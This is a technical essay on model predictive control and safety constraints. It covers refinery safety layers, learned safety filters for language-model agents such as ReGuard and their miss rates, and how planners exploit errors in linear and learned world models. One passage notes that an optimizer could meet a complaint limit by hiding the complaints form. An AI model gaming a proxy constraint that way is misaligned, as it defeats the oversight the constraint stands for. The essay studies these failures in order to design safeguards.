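| Largest error without feedback | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | no limit |
| Largest error with feedback | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

An error of 1 degree halves to 0.5, and the worst disturbance brings it back to 1, so the error never exceeds 1 degree. The controller can plan as if there were no disturbances, as long as the planned temperatures stay at or below 61 degrees. Engineers call this tube MPC because the actual temperatures stay inside a tube around the planned ones, here 1 degree wide on each side.

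The heater also needs a margin. The correction can add or remove up to half a degree of heat, so the planned heat has to stay within 0.5 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 3. If the planned heat were 3, the controller would have no power left to correct a cold tank.

This guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, but someone has to supply the bound. If disturbances can reach 0.8 degrees, the error can reach 1.6 degrees, and a plan at 61 can take the tank to 62.6. Past records give only limited support for a bound. If engineers record 1,000 steps without a disturbance above 0.5, and the disturbances are independent, the records are still consistent at 95 percent confidence with a rate of 3 larger ones per 1,000 steps. For a controller that runs every minute, that is about four a day.

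The guarantee also covers only the measured temperature. If the thermometer reads 1 degree low, the tank can reach 63 degrees while the measured temperature never exceeds 62.

Zeilinger and colleagues combine the margin with soft constraints. The margin covers disturbances up to the size engineers expect, and for larger ones the controller breaks the limit by as little as it can. This design is sensible for a limit on product quality, but for a limit that keeps a reactor from bursting, engineers want a safeguard that works even if the disturbance bound, the model and the thermometer are all wrong.

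### The layers around the controller

Several layers of equipment and people protect a process plant. The first layer is the PID loops beneath the MPC controller. If a measurement still drifts too far, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If it drifts further, an independent safety system, with its own sensors and logic, closes valves or cuts the power at fixed limits. Relief valves then release excess pressure. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, so it needs no forecast, software or electricity. Evacuation procedures and the emergency services provide protection outside the plant.

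The main international standard for these safety systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the European version as relevant good practice. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required the ordinary control system to be separate from the safety system, and independent enough not to compromise it, unless the control system itself met the standard. If the failure of a device, such as a sensor, would both upset the plant and create the need for a shutdown, the two systems could share it only if an analysis showed that the overall risk was acceptable.

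Other clauses normally require a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that doesn't go through the safety system's logic. Designers must also define the safe state for each safety function in advance. Once the safety system has put the plant in a safe state, the plant normally stays there until someone resets it.

IEC 61511 gives ordinary control systems very little credit for safety. Under the first edition, a plant's risk assessment could claim only that a control system outside the standard reduced a risk by a factor of less than 10, so designers had to assume that it would fail more than one time in ten when needed to prevent an accident. IEC was cautious because the control system may itself start the accident. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that the second edition allows a factor of exactly 10 but limits how often a plant can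 claim it. If the control system caused the problem, the assessment can count it as at most one layer of protection against the resulting accident. MPC acts through this ordinary equipment, so a better optimizer does not increase the risk reduction a plant can claim.

Independence matters because it allows engineers to multiply the layers' failure rates. According to HSE's guidance, the best rate designers can claim for a control system that isn't safety-related is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. An operator typically fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If the safety system fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, all three layers fail together about once in 114,000 years.

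Now suppose that in 1 percent of control failures, the same fault also disables the alarm and the safety system, perhaps because all three use one thermometer. All three then fail together about once in 1,100 years, a hundred times as often as before. Making the safety system ten times more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining accidents come from the shared fault. IEC therefore requires designers to look for such faults, and gives the example of a material that could clog both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors. HSE recommends using different technologies for different layers, and prefers simple technology to complex.

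Separation also lets engineers retune the controller without having to prove again that the shutdown works. This matters because, as the 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) notes, they change control systems far more often than safety systems. But manufacturers increasingly connect the two through shared networks and workstations, and a few run both on the same processor. The association says that independence is harder to demonstrate in these designs, and that the risk of cyberattack rises with integration.

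These layers make it hard to say how much of a refinery's safety record is due to MPC. When a controller makes a bad move and the safety system shuts the plant down, the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt. Data-centre cooling and insulin pumps also have safeguards outside the optimizer. A system without such safeguards could have a much worse record than a refinery, even with an equally good controller.

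### What a constraint on a general predictor would need

The constraint on the tank works because the harm is a number that a model can forecast and a thermometer can check, and because engineers have a bound on the forecast's error. Few of the harms that people worry about with general AI systems meet these conditions:

| Requirement | Quantity to limit | How soon someone can measure it | Bound on forecast error |
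|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tank below 62 degrees | Temperature | At the next step | From plant tests |
| Keep an order under $50 | Total in the cart | Before paying | Close to zero |
| Don't start a bank run | Withdrawals | Hours or days later | Unknown |
| Don't mislead customers | No agreed quantity | Perhaps never | Unknown |

The order total is as good a constraint as the temperature, and in some ways better. The payment software can refuse any order above $50, whatever the agent forecasts. If a bank enforces the limit on its own computers, the limit is also independent of the agent, much like a safety system with its own sensor.

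The bank run is harder. A designer could limit the forecast number of withdrawals, but the controller would need a margin for forecast error, and nobody knows how large it should be. As with most messages, feedback comes too late to shrink the error.

A designer might instead limit the probability of harm. Suppose each action may carry at most a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, and the predictor's probabilities can be wrong by one in a thousand. A controller that subtracts the error from the limit, as the tank's controller does, gets a negative number, so it can't allow any action. If it ignores the error, it may allow actions whose risk is about a thousand times the limit. Checking the predictor is also difficult, because it would take millions of similar cases to see whether one-in-a-million events happen as rarely as forecast.

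To write a constraint against misleading customers, the designer has to choose a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints. An optimizer could meet a limit on complaints by being honest or by making the complaints form hard to find. Both satisfy the constraint equally well, and the second may score better on the optimizer's objective.

### Guardrails that learn when to intervene

Some researchers train a network to estimate which actions lead to harm, because nobody can write the constraint as a formula. In control engineering, a safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) presents ReGuard, a safety filter for agents based on language models.

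They define failure as a region of outcomes, such as a collision or an overdrawn account. A margin function, ℓ, gives the distance from that region, and is negative inside it. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the best possible sequence of actions would still allow:

```
V(state) = max over policies of [ min over all future times of ℓ ]
safe set = all states with V ≥ 0
```

For the car approaching the wall, ℓ is the distance to the wall. At 100 metres and 30 metres per second, V is 10, because full braking would stop the car 10 metres short. At 70 metres and the same speed, V is −20, and the car can no longer avoid the wall even though it hasn't hit it yet. The safe set is therefore the set of states that satisfy the car controller's stopping condition.

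The filter has a monitor that estimates V for each proposed action and a fallback policy designed to keep V as high as possible. If the estimate is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback supplies the action. Most guardrails for language models only block dangerous outputs, which doesn't prevent harm that will happen unless the system acts.

Pandya and colleagues trained both parts together by reinforcement learning, with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as the starting point. In the main test, the model read a text description of a simulated car's position and of the obstacles ahead, and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. The table shows how often the car reached its goal, and how often it crashed or left the road, with different guardrails doing the steering:

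| Guardrail | Reached goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained to copy the exact-position guardrail's judgements | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on the simulated consequences of each action worked far better than training on another model's assessment of the action. ReGuard also did much better than GPT-5, though GPT-5 might have improved with more reasoning.

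With an exact V and the true state, the filter would guarantee safety from any state in the safe set. ReGuard only estimates V, with no bound on the error. Its mistakes were mostly unsafe actions that it passed as safe. It hardly ever rejected an action that the best fallback could have recovered from, but it caught only 56 percent of the actions that its own fallback could not recover from. A designer could make the monitor stricter by requiring V to exceed some margin instead of zero, as in tube MPC, but would need an error bound to choose the margin.

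The researchers also used ReGuard to protect three language-model agents that did the steering themselves, and compared it with a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That monitor could not reliably detect danger early enough for any fallback to help. At 70 metres from the wall, it would predict that the car would still have 40 metres of clear road a second later, and let it continue.

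By the process industry's standards, ReGuard is not very independent of the agents it protects. One of the three agents was the same Llama model that ReGuard started from, and the other two came from the same family. Like the agents, ReGuard also depended on text descriptions of the road. If a description leaves out an obstacle, both the agent and ReGuard can miss it.

Other recent filters evaluate the text a model writes rather than the consequences of that text. Pandya and colleagues cite Karnik and Bansal's *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), which steers a model towards safer outputs, and Chen, As and Krause's *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), which learns constraints that software can enforce as the model generates text. Software may be able to keep a model's output inside a learned region every time, but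 the region is still only an estimate of which outputs are harmless.

A second test used a simulated online shop. The guardrail had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. In one case, seven items cost $469.89. An unprotected Llama agent removed five items but left one that cost $101.99, so it finished at $118.98. ReGuard finished at $40.94. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The test is small, and the task doesn't really need a learned guardrail. Ordinary software could add up the prices, try all 21 ways of removing five items from seven, and refuse to check out if none worked.

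The third test is closer to the problem of open-ended actions. The AI system could only give advice, in whole sentences, to a driver simulated by a language model. The researchers told the guardrail the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver to take it. With a cooperative driver, the failure rate fell from 54.7 percent to 25.4 percent. With a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice, it fell from 67.8 percent to 57.1 percent. The guardrail adapted to this driver by stressing the danger and writing the recommended direction in capital letters.

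Even when it had the right answer, a guardrail that acted through words failed more than half the time with a reluctant driver. Pandya and colleagues say that their method needs a simulator that gives reliable information about harm during training, and that many tasks don't have one. A driving simulator can tell from the positions of a car and an obstacle whether the car has hit it. Training the same kind of filter to prevent bank runs would require a simulator that correctly predicts how depositors respond to a letter, which is the forecast that the general predictor was supposed to supply.

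## Checking whether the optimizer exploits errors in the model

A model can be right about nearly every plan and still mislead an optimizer, because the optimizer picks the plan with the best forecast. That forecast can be the best either because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. Researchers call the second case model exploitation. Refinery engineers have dealt with one form of it for decades, and in a small linear model they can find and repair the weak spots. In 2026, researchers measured the same problem in learned world models, where it is much harder to find.

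### Why the best forecast is often an error

Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, as often too high as too low. If a planner picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, that score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 3.2 points too high. The model has no bias, but picking the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse.

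An inflated forecast does no harm if the optimizer still chooses the best plan. For example, a model that adds 3 points to every plan's score leads to the same choices as a perfect model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation as a ranking error, in which the model ranks one policy, or rule for acting, above another that is actually better.

A few badly overrated plans are enough to spoil the top of the ranking. Suppose the true scores of ordinary plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model scores these plans exactly right. But one plan in 1,000 is faulty, with a true score of 0 and a forecast of 5:

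| Plans compared | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

More search improves results at first. Once the planner compares enough plans to find ones the model wrongly rates highly, the predicted result keeps improving while the actual result gets worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that when a system learns to act by using a model, a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once the system optimizes against it.

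### Two inputs with the same effect

In a refinery, the problem often starts with two inputs that do nearly the same thing. Suppose a plant test gives the model on the left, but in the real plant, on the right, the two inputs have identical effects:

```
model                        plant
y₁ = u₁ + u₂                 y₁ = u₁ + u₂
y₂ = u₁ + 1.01·u₂            y₂ = u₁ + u₂
```

Every number in the model is within 1 percent of the truth. The controller has to raise the second output by 0.1 without changing the first. In the model, the second output minus the first equals 0.01 times the second input, so the controller raises the second input by 10 and lowers the first input by 10 to keep the first output steady. In the plant, the two moves cancel out and neither output changes.

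Measuring again makes things worse because the second output is still 0.1 too low, so the controller changes the inputs by another −10 and +10, and continues until one reaches its limit. If the true gain is 1 + t instead of 1.01, the bias update multiplies the error by 1 − t/0.01 at each step. The correction therefore works only if the true gain is between 1.00 and 1.02, and at 0.99 the error doubles at each step.

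Engineers call such a model ill-conditioned, meaning that some combinations of input moves have far weaker effects than others. Raising both inputs by 1 raises each output by about 2, but raising one and lowering the other changes the second output by only 0.01. The condition number, the ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest for moves of the same size, is about 400. A test error of 0.01 is trivial compared with the strong effect but as large as the weak one.

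Real plants have many such combinations. Qin and Badgwell cite the temperatures on neighbouring trays of a distillation column, which respond almost identically to every input. They point out that the difficulty is inherent in the process, so any control method has to deal with it. Even with a perfect model, a controller could separate the two temperatures only by making very large changes to the inputs.

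Large moves also magnify faults in the equipment. *Robustness of MPC and Disturbance Models for Multivariable Ill-conditioned Processes* (Pannocchia and Rawlings, 2001) studies a simulated column whose two inputs are the flow of liquid returned to the top and the flow of vapour boiled up from the bottom. If both flows rise by 1 unit, the model forecasts that the first output will eventually rise by 0.014. But if the first flow actually rises by 1.2 and the second by 0.8, the output rises by 0.36, or 26 times as much. When the two flows had errors in opposite directions, the controller performed poorly with the standard bias update. It performed much better when it attributed forecast errors to the inputs rather than the outputs, which no industrial product did at the time.

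### What the industrial remedies give up

One remedy is to remove the weak direction from the model. Honeywell's RMPCT splits the model into independent directions, from strongest to weakest, and discards those below a threshold. In the example, it would treat the two outputs as one and raise their average by 0.05, so it could no longer control them separately. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi, 2022) warns that a low threshold can leave a false direction in the model, while a high one can remove a weak effect needed to control the plant. The result also depends on the units of measurement. In one of the paper's examples, rescaling the variables reduces the condition number from 11.7 to 2.7.

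DMC-plus instead penalizes the size of input moves. With a weight of 0.01 on the squared moves, the best plan in the example changes from −10 and +10 to 0 and 0.05. Neither output fully reaches its target, and the controller responds more slowly. The penalty also slows the exploitation without stopping it. Half of the original error remains on each output, and opposite moves would still fix it according to the model, so the controller makes further moves of −0.025 and +0.025 at every step. At one step a minute, each input would drift 10 units from where it started in less than seven hours if nothing else stopped it. Qin and Badgwell knew of no method for choosing penalties that would keep every combination of inputs and outputs well conditioned.

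The third remedy is to adjust the model before using it. If the engineers know that the two inputs are equivalent, they can change 1.01 to 1. The optimizer then has no false direction to use, and if the targets conflict, it has to give up the less important one. If the inputs do differ, the engineers can deliberately make the model less accurate by increasing the difference, say from 1.01 to 1.09, so that the optimizer plans smaller moves.

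The table shows what one step of each remedy would do in the plant, where the first output should stay at 0 and the second should rise by 0.1:

| Remedy | Input moves | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10, +10 | 0, 0 |
| Discard the weak direction | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Penalize input moves | 0, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Make the inputs identical, rank the second output first | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.1, 0.1 |

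None of them meets both targets, because the plant can't. They only stop the controller from making huge moves in the attempt.

### Finding the weak directions in a refinery model

Repairing a matrix by hand is slow. In slides that accompany their paper, O'Connor and colleagues work through a model with three inputs and three outputs. They measure each pair of inputs and outputs by its relative gain, which grows without limit as the two inputs become equivalent. In practice, the relative gain should stay below about 12, but the two inputs above have a relative gain of 101. Changing one gain in the three-by-three model from 6.1 to 6.6 reduces the relative gain of one pair from 61 to 11 but raises that of another from 6.8 to 16.5, so the engineer has to start again.

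Two of the three authors work at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, whose models are too large to repair conveniently this way. Their method scales the gains and rounds each one to the nearest value on a fixed grid of 1, 0.917, 0.840 and so on, where each value is 11/12 of the one before. After rounding, any two inputs either have exactly proportional effects on a pair of outputs or differ enough to keep the relative gain at 12 or less. No gain changes by more than 4.35 percent, and one pass through the matrix is enough.

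In a test on training data from a simulated debutanizer, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquids, 11 pairs exceeded the limit before rounding. One involved an analyser that measures heavy material in the top product and a temperature that indicates the same thing. The model treated them as slightly independent. This makes little difference until the analyser drifts and the controller tries to hold one reading at its upper limit and the other at its lower limit. The optimizer then uses the small false difference to push the column in unreasonable directions, without reducing the errors. With the repaired model, the controller stops trying to hold the less important reading at its limit.

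Rounding can also create a false degree of freedom or remove a real one if a gain falls just on the wrong side of a boundary. O'Connor and colleagues cite a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers deleted a gain they considered insignificant and made the controller unstable. They therefore treat rounding as a first step. Someone who knows the process then has to check the result and simulate the optimizer's choices.

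A model that passes this check with every instrument working can still fail it when one stops. Harb, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, studied a catalytic cracking unit with 8 inputs and 13 outputs. Two of the inputs are the flows of light and heavy gas oil drawn from a column. One measure of product quality responds to the light flow but not the heavy one. If the controller loses that measurement, the two flows look almost interchangeable, and the optimizer can start trading one against the other. The full matrix was well conditioned, but removing a single output created this kind of problem in 4 of the 13 cases.

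Harb and colleagues' program checks every case in which up to six outputs are missing, a total of 4,095 smaller models. It adjusted 20 of the 43 nonzero gains, by an average of 5.16 percent. The largest change was 22.4 percent, and the program sends any change above 20 percent to an engineer for approval. It can hold trusted gains constant, and it never reverses a gain's sign, as an earlier version of the method would have done in one case. The researchers haven't yet simulated the unit with the repaired model, so they have shown that the matrix is better conditioned but not that the controller performs better.

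Qin and Badgwell thought it nearly impossible to check in advance every combination a controller might meet. This has since become possible for a controller with 13 outputs, but the largest controller in their survey had 603 outputs, and there are more than 60 trillion ways to lose six of them.

Engineers also have trouble understanding what a large optimizer is doing, even though they can read every number in its model. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, say staff often search through long tables to find out why a controller is cutting the feed. Their method matches each output at its limit with the input mainly responsible for holding it there. An engineer can then check whether the matches make physical sense and agree with the original design.

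### World models that get worse with more search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, checked whether planners exploit errors in three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM. These models forecast the future as a compressed description of an image, and the planner searches for actions whose final forecast is close to a description of the goal. The title refers to a known weakness of image classifiers. A program that adjusts an image to raise a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat may produce a mosaic of coloured blocks, which the classifier labels a tabby cat with 99 percent confidence.

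Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest forecast cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 iterations, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. They also tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which weights all the samples by their forecast cost instead of keeping only the best.

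Benchmarks usually report only whether the system eventually reaches the goal, often after several rounds of planning. Tian and colleagues instead carried out the current plan after every iteration of a single search, each time from the same starting point in a simulator. This shows whether the search found a working plan and then replaced it with a worse one.

On the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall to reach its goal. With DINO-WM and CEM, the share of the 148 problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The forecast cost kept falling as the plans got worse. In all 61 problems where a working plan could be compared with the failing plan that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower forecast cost. With LeWorldModel, success also fell, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77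 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

They call the share of solved problems that the final plan fails the adversarial rate. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner had a rate of 14 percent or more:

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
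| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |

The other six had rates of 8 percent or less, and two of them lost no problems. Exploitation is therefore common in these systems but not inevitable.

Another measurement supports the explanation that the planner selects for errors. The researchers ran 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and compared their forecast costs with their true costs. At iteration 10 on Wall, 85 percent of the difference in forecast cost between two plans appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 percent did, so most of the forecast difference between candidates was model error.

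An industrial engineer might try limiting the inputs. Restricting every action to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. The rate on Cube stayed at 16 percent because only 3 percent of the actions there had been out of range. The adversarial plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicts incorrectly. The limits also made the planner slightly less successful on Cube and TwoRoom.

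The model's own output didn't reveal the failures either. Tian and colleagues tested how well several scores separated working plans from failing ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The forecast cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the forecast outcome to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other measures of unfamiliarity reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The planner has already searched for a forecast that ends near the goal, so the forecast looks normal whether or not the plan works. A model confidence index like the one in Aspen Target could miss failing plans if it used only the forecast outcome.

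Stronger search doesn't always lead to more exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal safely. Every planner's forecasts were too optimistic by a similar amount, 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step horizon and 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. There was no sign that adding a gradient-based optimizer to a sampling planner increased exploitation. The learned terminal value was deliberately optimistic, which accounts for at least some of the error.

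### Checking a plan against its own forecast

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether a plan's actions agree with its forecast states. They trained a small second network to infer the agent's action between two successive states. During planning, this network infers actions from the forecast states, and the planner adds a penalty if they differ from the planned actions. The researchers call this the round-trip check.

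These models forecast only one state for every five actions, so the network can't recover each action separately. If an agent moves along a line, the steps 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 lead to the same place. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, a network trained to predict the sum explained 96 percent of its variation, while one trained to predict the individual actions did no better than always guessing the average. For each plan a, the planner then minimizes

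```
ĉ(a) + β·[ σ(ĉ) / σ(r) ]·r(a)
```

where ĉ is the forecast cost, r is the average squared mismatch between planned and recovered sums, and σ is the standard deviation across the current candidates. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch counts.

On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 and reduced the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. On Cube, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79. MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall improved the most, from 0.56 to 0.94. Planning took 0.2 to 3.1 percent longer.

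These figures are for a single plan carried out from start to finish. When the system replans along the way, as MPC does, it can recover from some bad plans. Replanning alone raised success on Wall to 0.88, and the check added only 0.01. The standard Wall test with replanning also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse. On Cube, the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81.

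The check has limits. It suits tasks where the effects of actions add up, but on Reacher, where an arm moves by turning its joints, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. It gave no significant benefit where the adversarial rate was already low, and on one such task success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The second network is also learned and has errors too. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 iterations reduced success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, possibly because the planner had begun to find plans that exploited errors in both networks.

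### Ensembles and other remedies

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns a model and uses it to learn how to act, encountered this problem long before current world models existed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the idea back at least to Schneider's 1996 work and says "model exploitation" became a standard term after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues. In 2019, Boney and colleagues showed a case much like Wall, in which the true result fell during planning while the forecast stayed high.

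A common remedy, which Boyalakuntla and colleagues apply to value functions, is to train several models and distrust plans on which they disagree. Chua and colleagues (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019) used such ensembles. A later method, MOPO, subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty from the forecast reward, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains:

```
adjusted score = average forecast − λ·u
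```

where u measures how far the forecasts differ and λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose three models score one plan at 9, 10 and 11 and another at 4, 12 and 20. The second plan has the higher average, 12 against 10. If u is the average squared distance from the mean and λ is 0.1, the adjusted scores are 9.9 for the first plan and 7.7 for the second, so the planner chooses the first.

An ensemble would also help with the refinery's two identical inputs if the errors came from noise. Models built from three separate plant tests might have gains of 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. For the moves −10 and +10, they forecast changes of +0.1, 0 and −0.1 in the second output, so their disagreement is as large as the effect the moves are meant to produce. But if a faulty instrument made every test give 1.01, all three models would give the same forecast and the penalty would be zero.

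On Wall, an ensemble of five predictors raised success from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. The trouble came from a mistake in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Models trained on the same data can easily share a mistake like this.

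Other methods keep the planner close to the model's training data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) uses the model only where its estimated uncertainty is below a threshold. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) goes further and, during training, evaluates its model only at combinations of state and action that the system has recorded. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) searches around the action that an existing policy would take, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Each of these methods misses some good plans because they are unfamiliar. Staying very close to past behaviour avoids most model errors but leaves the planner little room to improve on that behaviour.

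Developers can also look for the model's errors and train it to reduce them. The method in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered examples. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains a model to compare the action somebody took with alternatives, and reports smaller gaps between forecast and actual results for LeWorldModel and another world model. Plan2Explore, which *World Models* describes, rewards an agent for visiting states where its models disagree, so that it can collect data there. This is easy in a simulator, but a refinery wouldn't let a controller seek out poorly understood operating conditions.

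### Why a general predictor is harder to repair

A linear model with five inputs has at most five independent directions, and standard software can rank them by strength almost instantly. Because the model is linear, the weak directions are the same in every state of the plant, so one list covers every plan the optimizer could make. Engineers can then decide which directions on the list are real. At the debutanizer, for example, they know that the temperature and the analyser measure the same thing.

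In a general predictor, the effect of an action depends on the situation, so a list of directions made for one situation may not apply to the next. Text also has no fixed set of directions to list. If a model forecasts different effects for two nearly identical messages, the difference could be real, or it could be an error like 1.01 where the true value is 1, and there may be no process knowledge to determine which.

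Tian and colleagues' test doesn't need a list, but it requires carrying out the plan from the same starting point after every iteration. This is possible in a simulator, but a bank testing 30 versions of a letter can't return its customers to their original state after each one.

Supporters of this kind of system can reply that better predictors leave less to exploit, and the Wall results are good evidence for this. After the researchers corrected the position labels and retrained the model, the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent and success rose from 0.39 to 0.82, without any check on the plans. Retraining on the original labels made little difference.

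That improvement came from finding a specific fault. The usual measure of accuracy hadn't revealed it, because DINO-WM's error on held-out data looked normal before the correction. On TwoRoom, an adjustment to LeWorldModel reduced this error from 0.066 to 0.012, yet the adversarial rate rose from 7 to 10 percent. The small rise could be chance, but reducing the error by more than four-fifths didn't make the planner more reliable. O'Connor and colleagues describe a similar problem in refineries, where engineers who see erratic moves may conclude that the model is inaccurate and test the plant again, even though a good model can cause such moves if it is ill-conditioned.

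Average accuracy is a poor guide because it covers typical actions, and the optimizer looks for unusual ones. A better measure would be accuracy on the plans the optimizer chooses, which can be known only by carrying them out. More search can also cancel out an improvement in the model. If a better model reduces the share of faulty plans from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a planner that compares 1,000 plans will come across a faulty one in 0.1 percent of its decisions. A planner that compares a million will come across one in 63 percent of its decisions, as often as the smaller planner did with the worse model.

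## What deployed controllers have achieved

Refineries have used MPC for half a century despite these weaknesses, so its record is the natural evidence in its favour. Much of that record consists of vendors' counts of installations and developers' own reports of savings. It is much better evidence that controllers are useful than of how often they endanger a plant.

### Counting installations

Qin and Badgwell began collecting data from vendors in mid-1999 and counted more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as they had found about five years earlier. All but 93 used linear models. Refining accounted for 67 percent of the applications that vendors classified by industry. Most of the rest were in petrochemicals and chemicals, with growing numbers in paper, food, cars and aerospace.

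The total is only a rough guide because each vendor decided what to count as one application. One application could be a single controller that ran an entire chemical plant, or a car-engine controller of which several thousand copies had been sold. The count also leaves out controllers that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed themselves under licence, and those that Eastman Chemical developed in-house. It covers projects that vendors had carried out, so it doesn't show how many of the controllers were still running.

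Vendors also disagreed about how much of a plant one controller should run. The controller with 603 outputs belonged to an olefins plant, which makes ethylene and similar chemicals. Its vendor, AspenTech, preferred a single large controller wherever possible, while other vendors divided plants among smaller controllers. Forbes and colleagues give several reasons for dividing a plant. Engineers can find a faulty model more easily in a small controller, and they can switch that controller off while the others keep running. A large controller is also more likely than a small one to make unexpected moves when it loses one of its variables.

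Forbes and colleagues wrote in 2015 that many industries expected to use MPC. Saudi Aramco alone maintained more than 100 controllers at 20 facilities. These figures measure only adoption. The vendor survey counted installations, but not accidents, emergency shutdowns or hours of operation.

The financial record has gaps too. A 2008 review by Bauer and Craig, cited by Forbes and colleagues, found that industry's estimates of the benefits had little theoretical basis and relied heavily on oversimplified assumptions. The estimates also become harder to check over time, because after a few years the plant has usually changed so much that its performance before MPC is no longer a fair comparison.

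### Controllers that operators switch off

Operators sometimes switch off a controller because a sensible action looked like a mistake. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine with two steam pressures to adjust and two moisture readings to keep on target. A disturbance pushes both readings off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate control loops would return the first reading to its target and leave the second off target. The MPC controller moves the first reading past its target because this brings the second closer to its target.

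This is the better compromise by the sum of squared errors, which is 4 for errors of 0 and 2 points but 2 for errors of 1 and 1. But an operator who is used to separate loops sees a reading move toward its target and then go past it. In a controller with dozens of inputs, the reason for a move can be much harder to see.

Some operators wrongly leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem in the plant. At Saudi Aramco, facilities where operators attended basic MPC training and talked regularly with the engineers clearly made more use of their controllers.

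When operators switch off an MPC controller, the PID loops keep running, so the refinery loses little more than the extra profit MPC would have earned. They can therefore switch it off on a vague suspicion, without first proving that something is wrong.

### Controllers that get worse with age

A controller's model becomes less accurate as the plant changes, and the people who could repair it may have left. Forbes and colleagues describe how experts install a controller and then hand its maintenance to staff who rarely work with such models. Engineers who understand both the process and the control software are scarce. If the modelling software is hard to use, the staff may put off updating the model or choose a bad one.

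A controller that updated its own model would avoid some of this. Qin and Badgwell found a strong market for such a controller, but only two adaptive products had reached the market by 1999. They also found no good way to tell whether a model had seriously deteriorated since the controller was installed.

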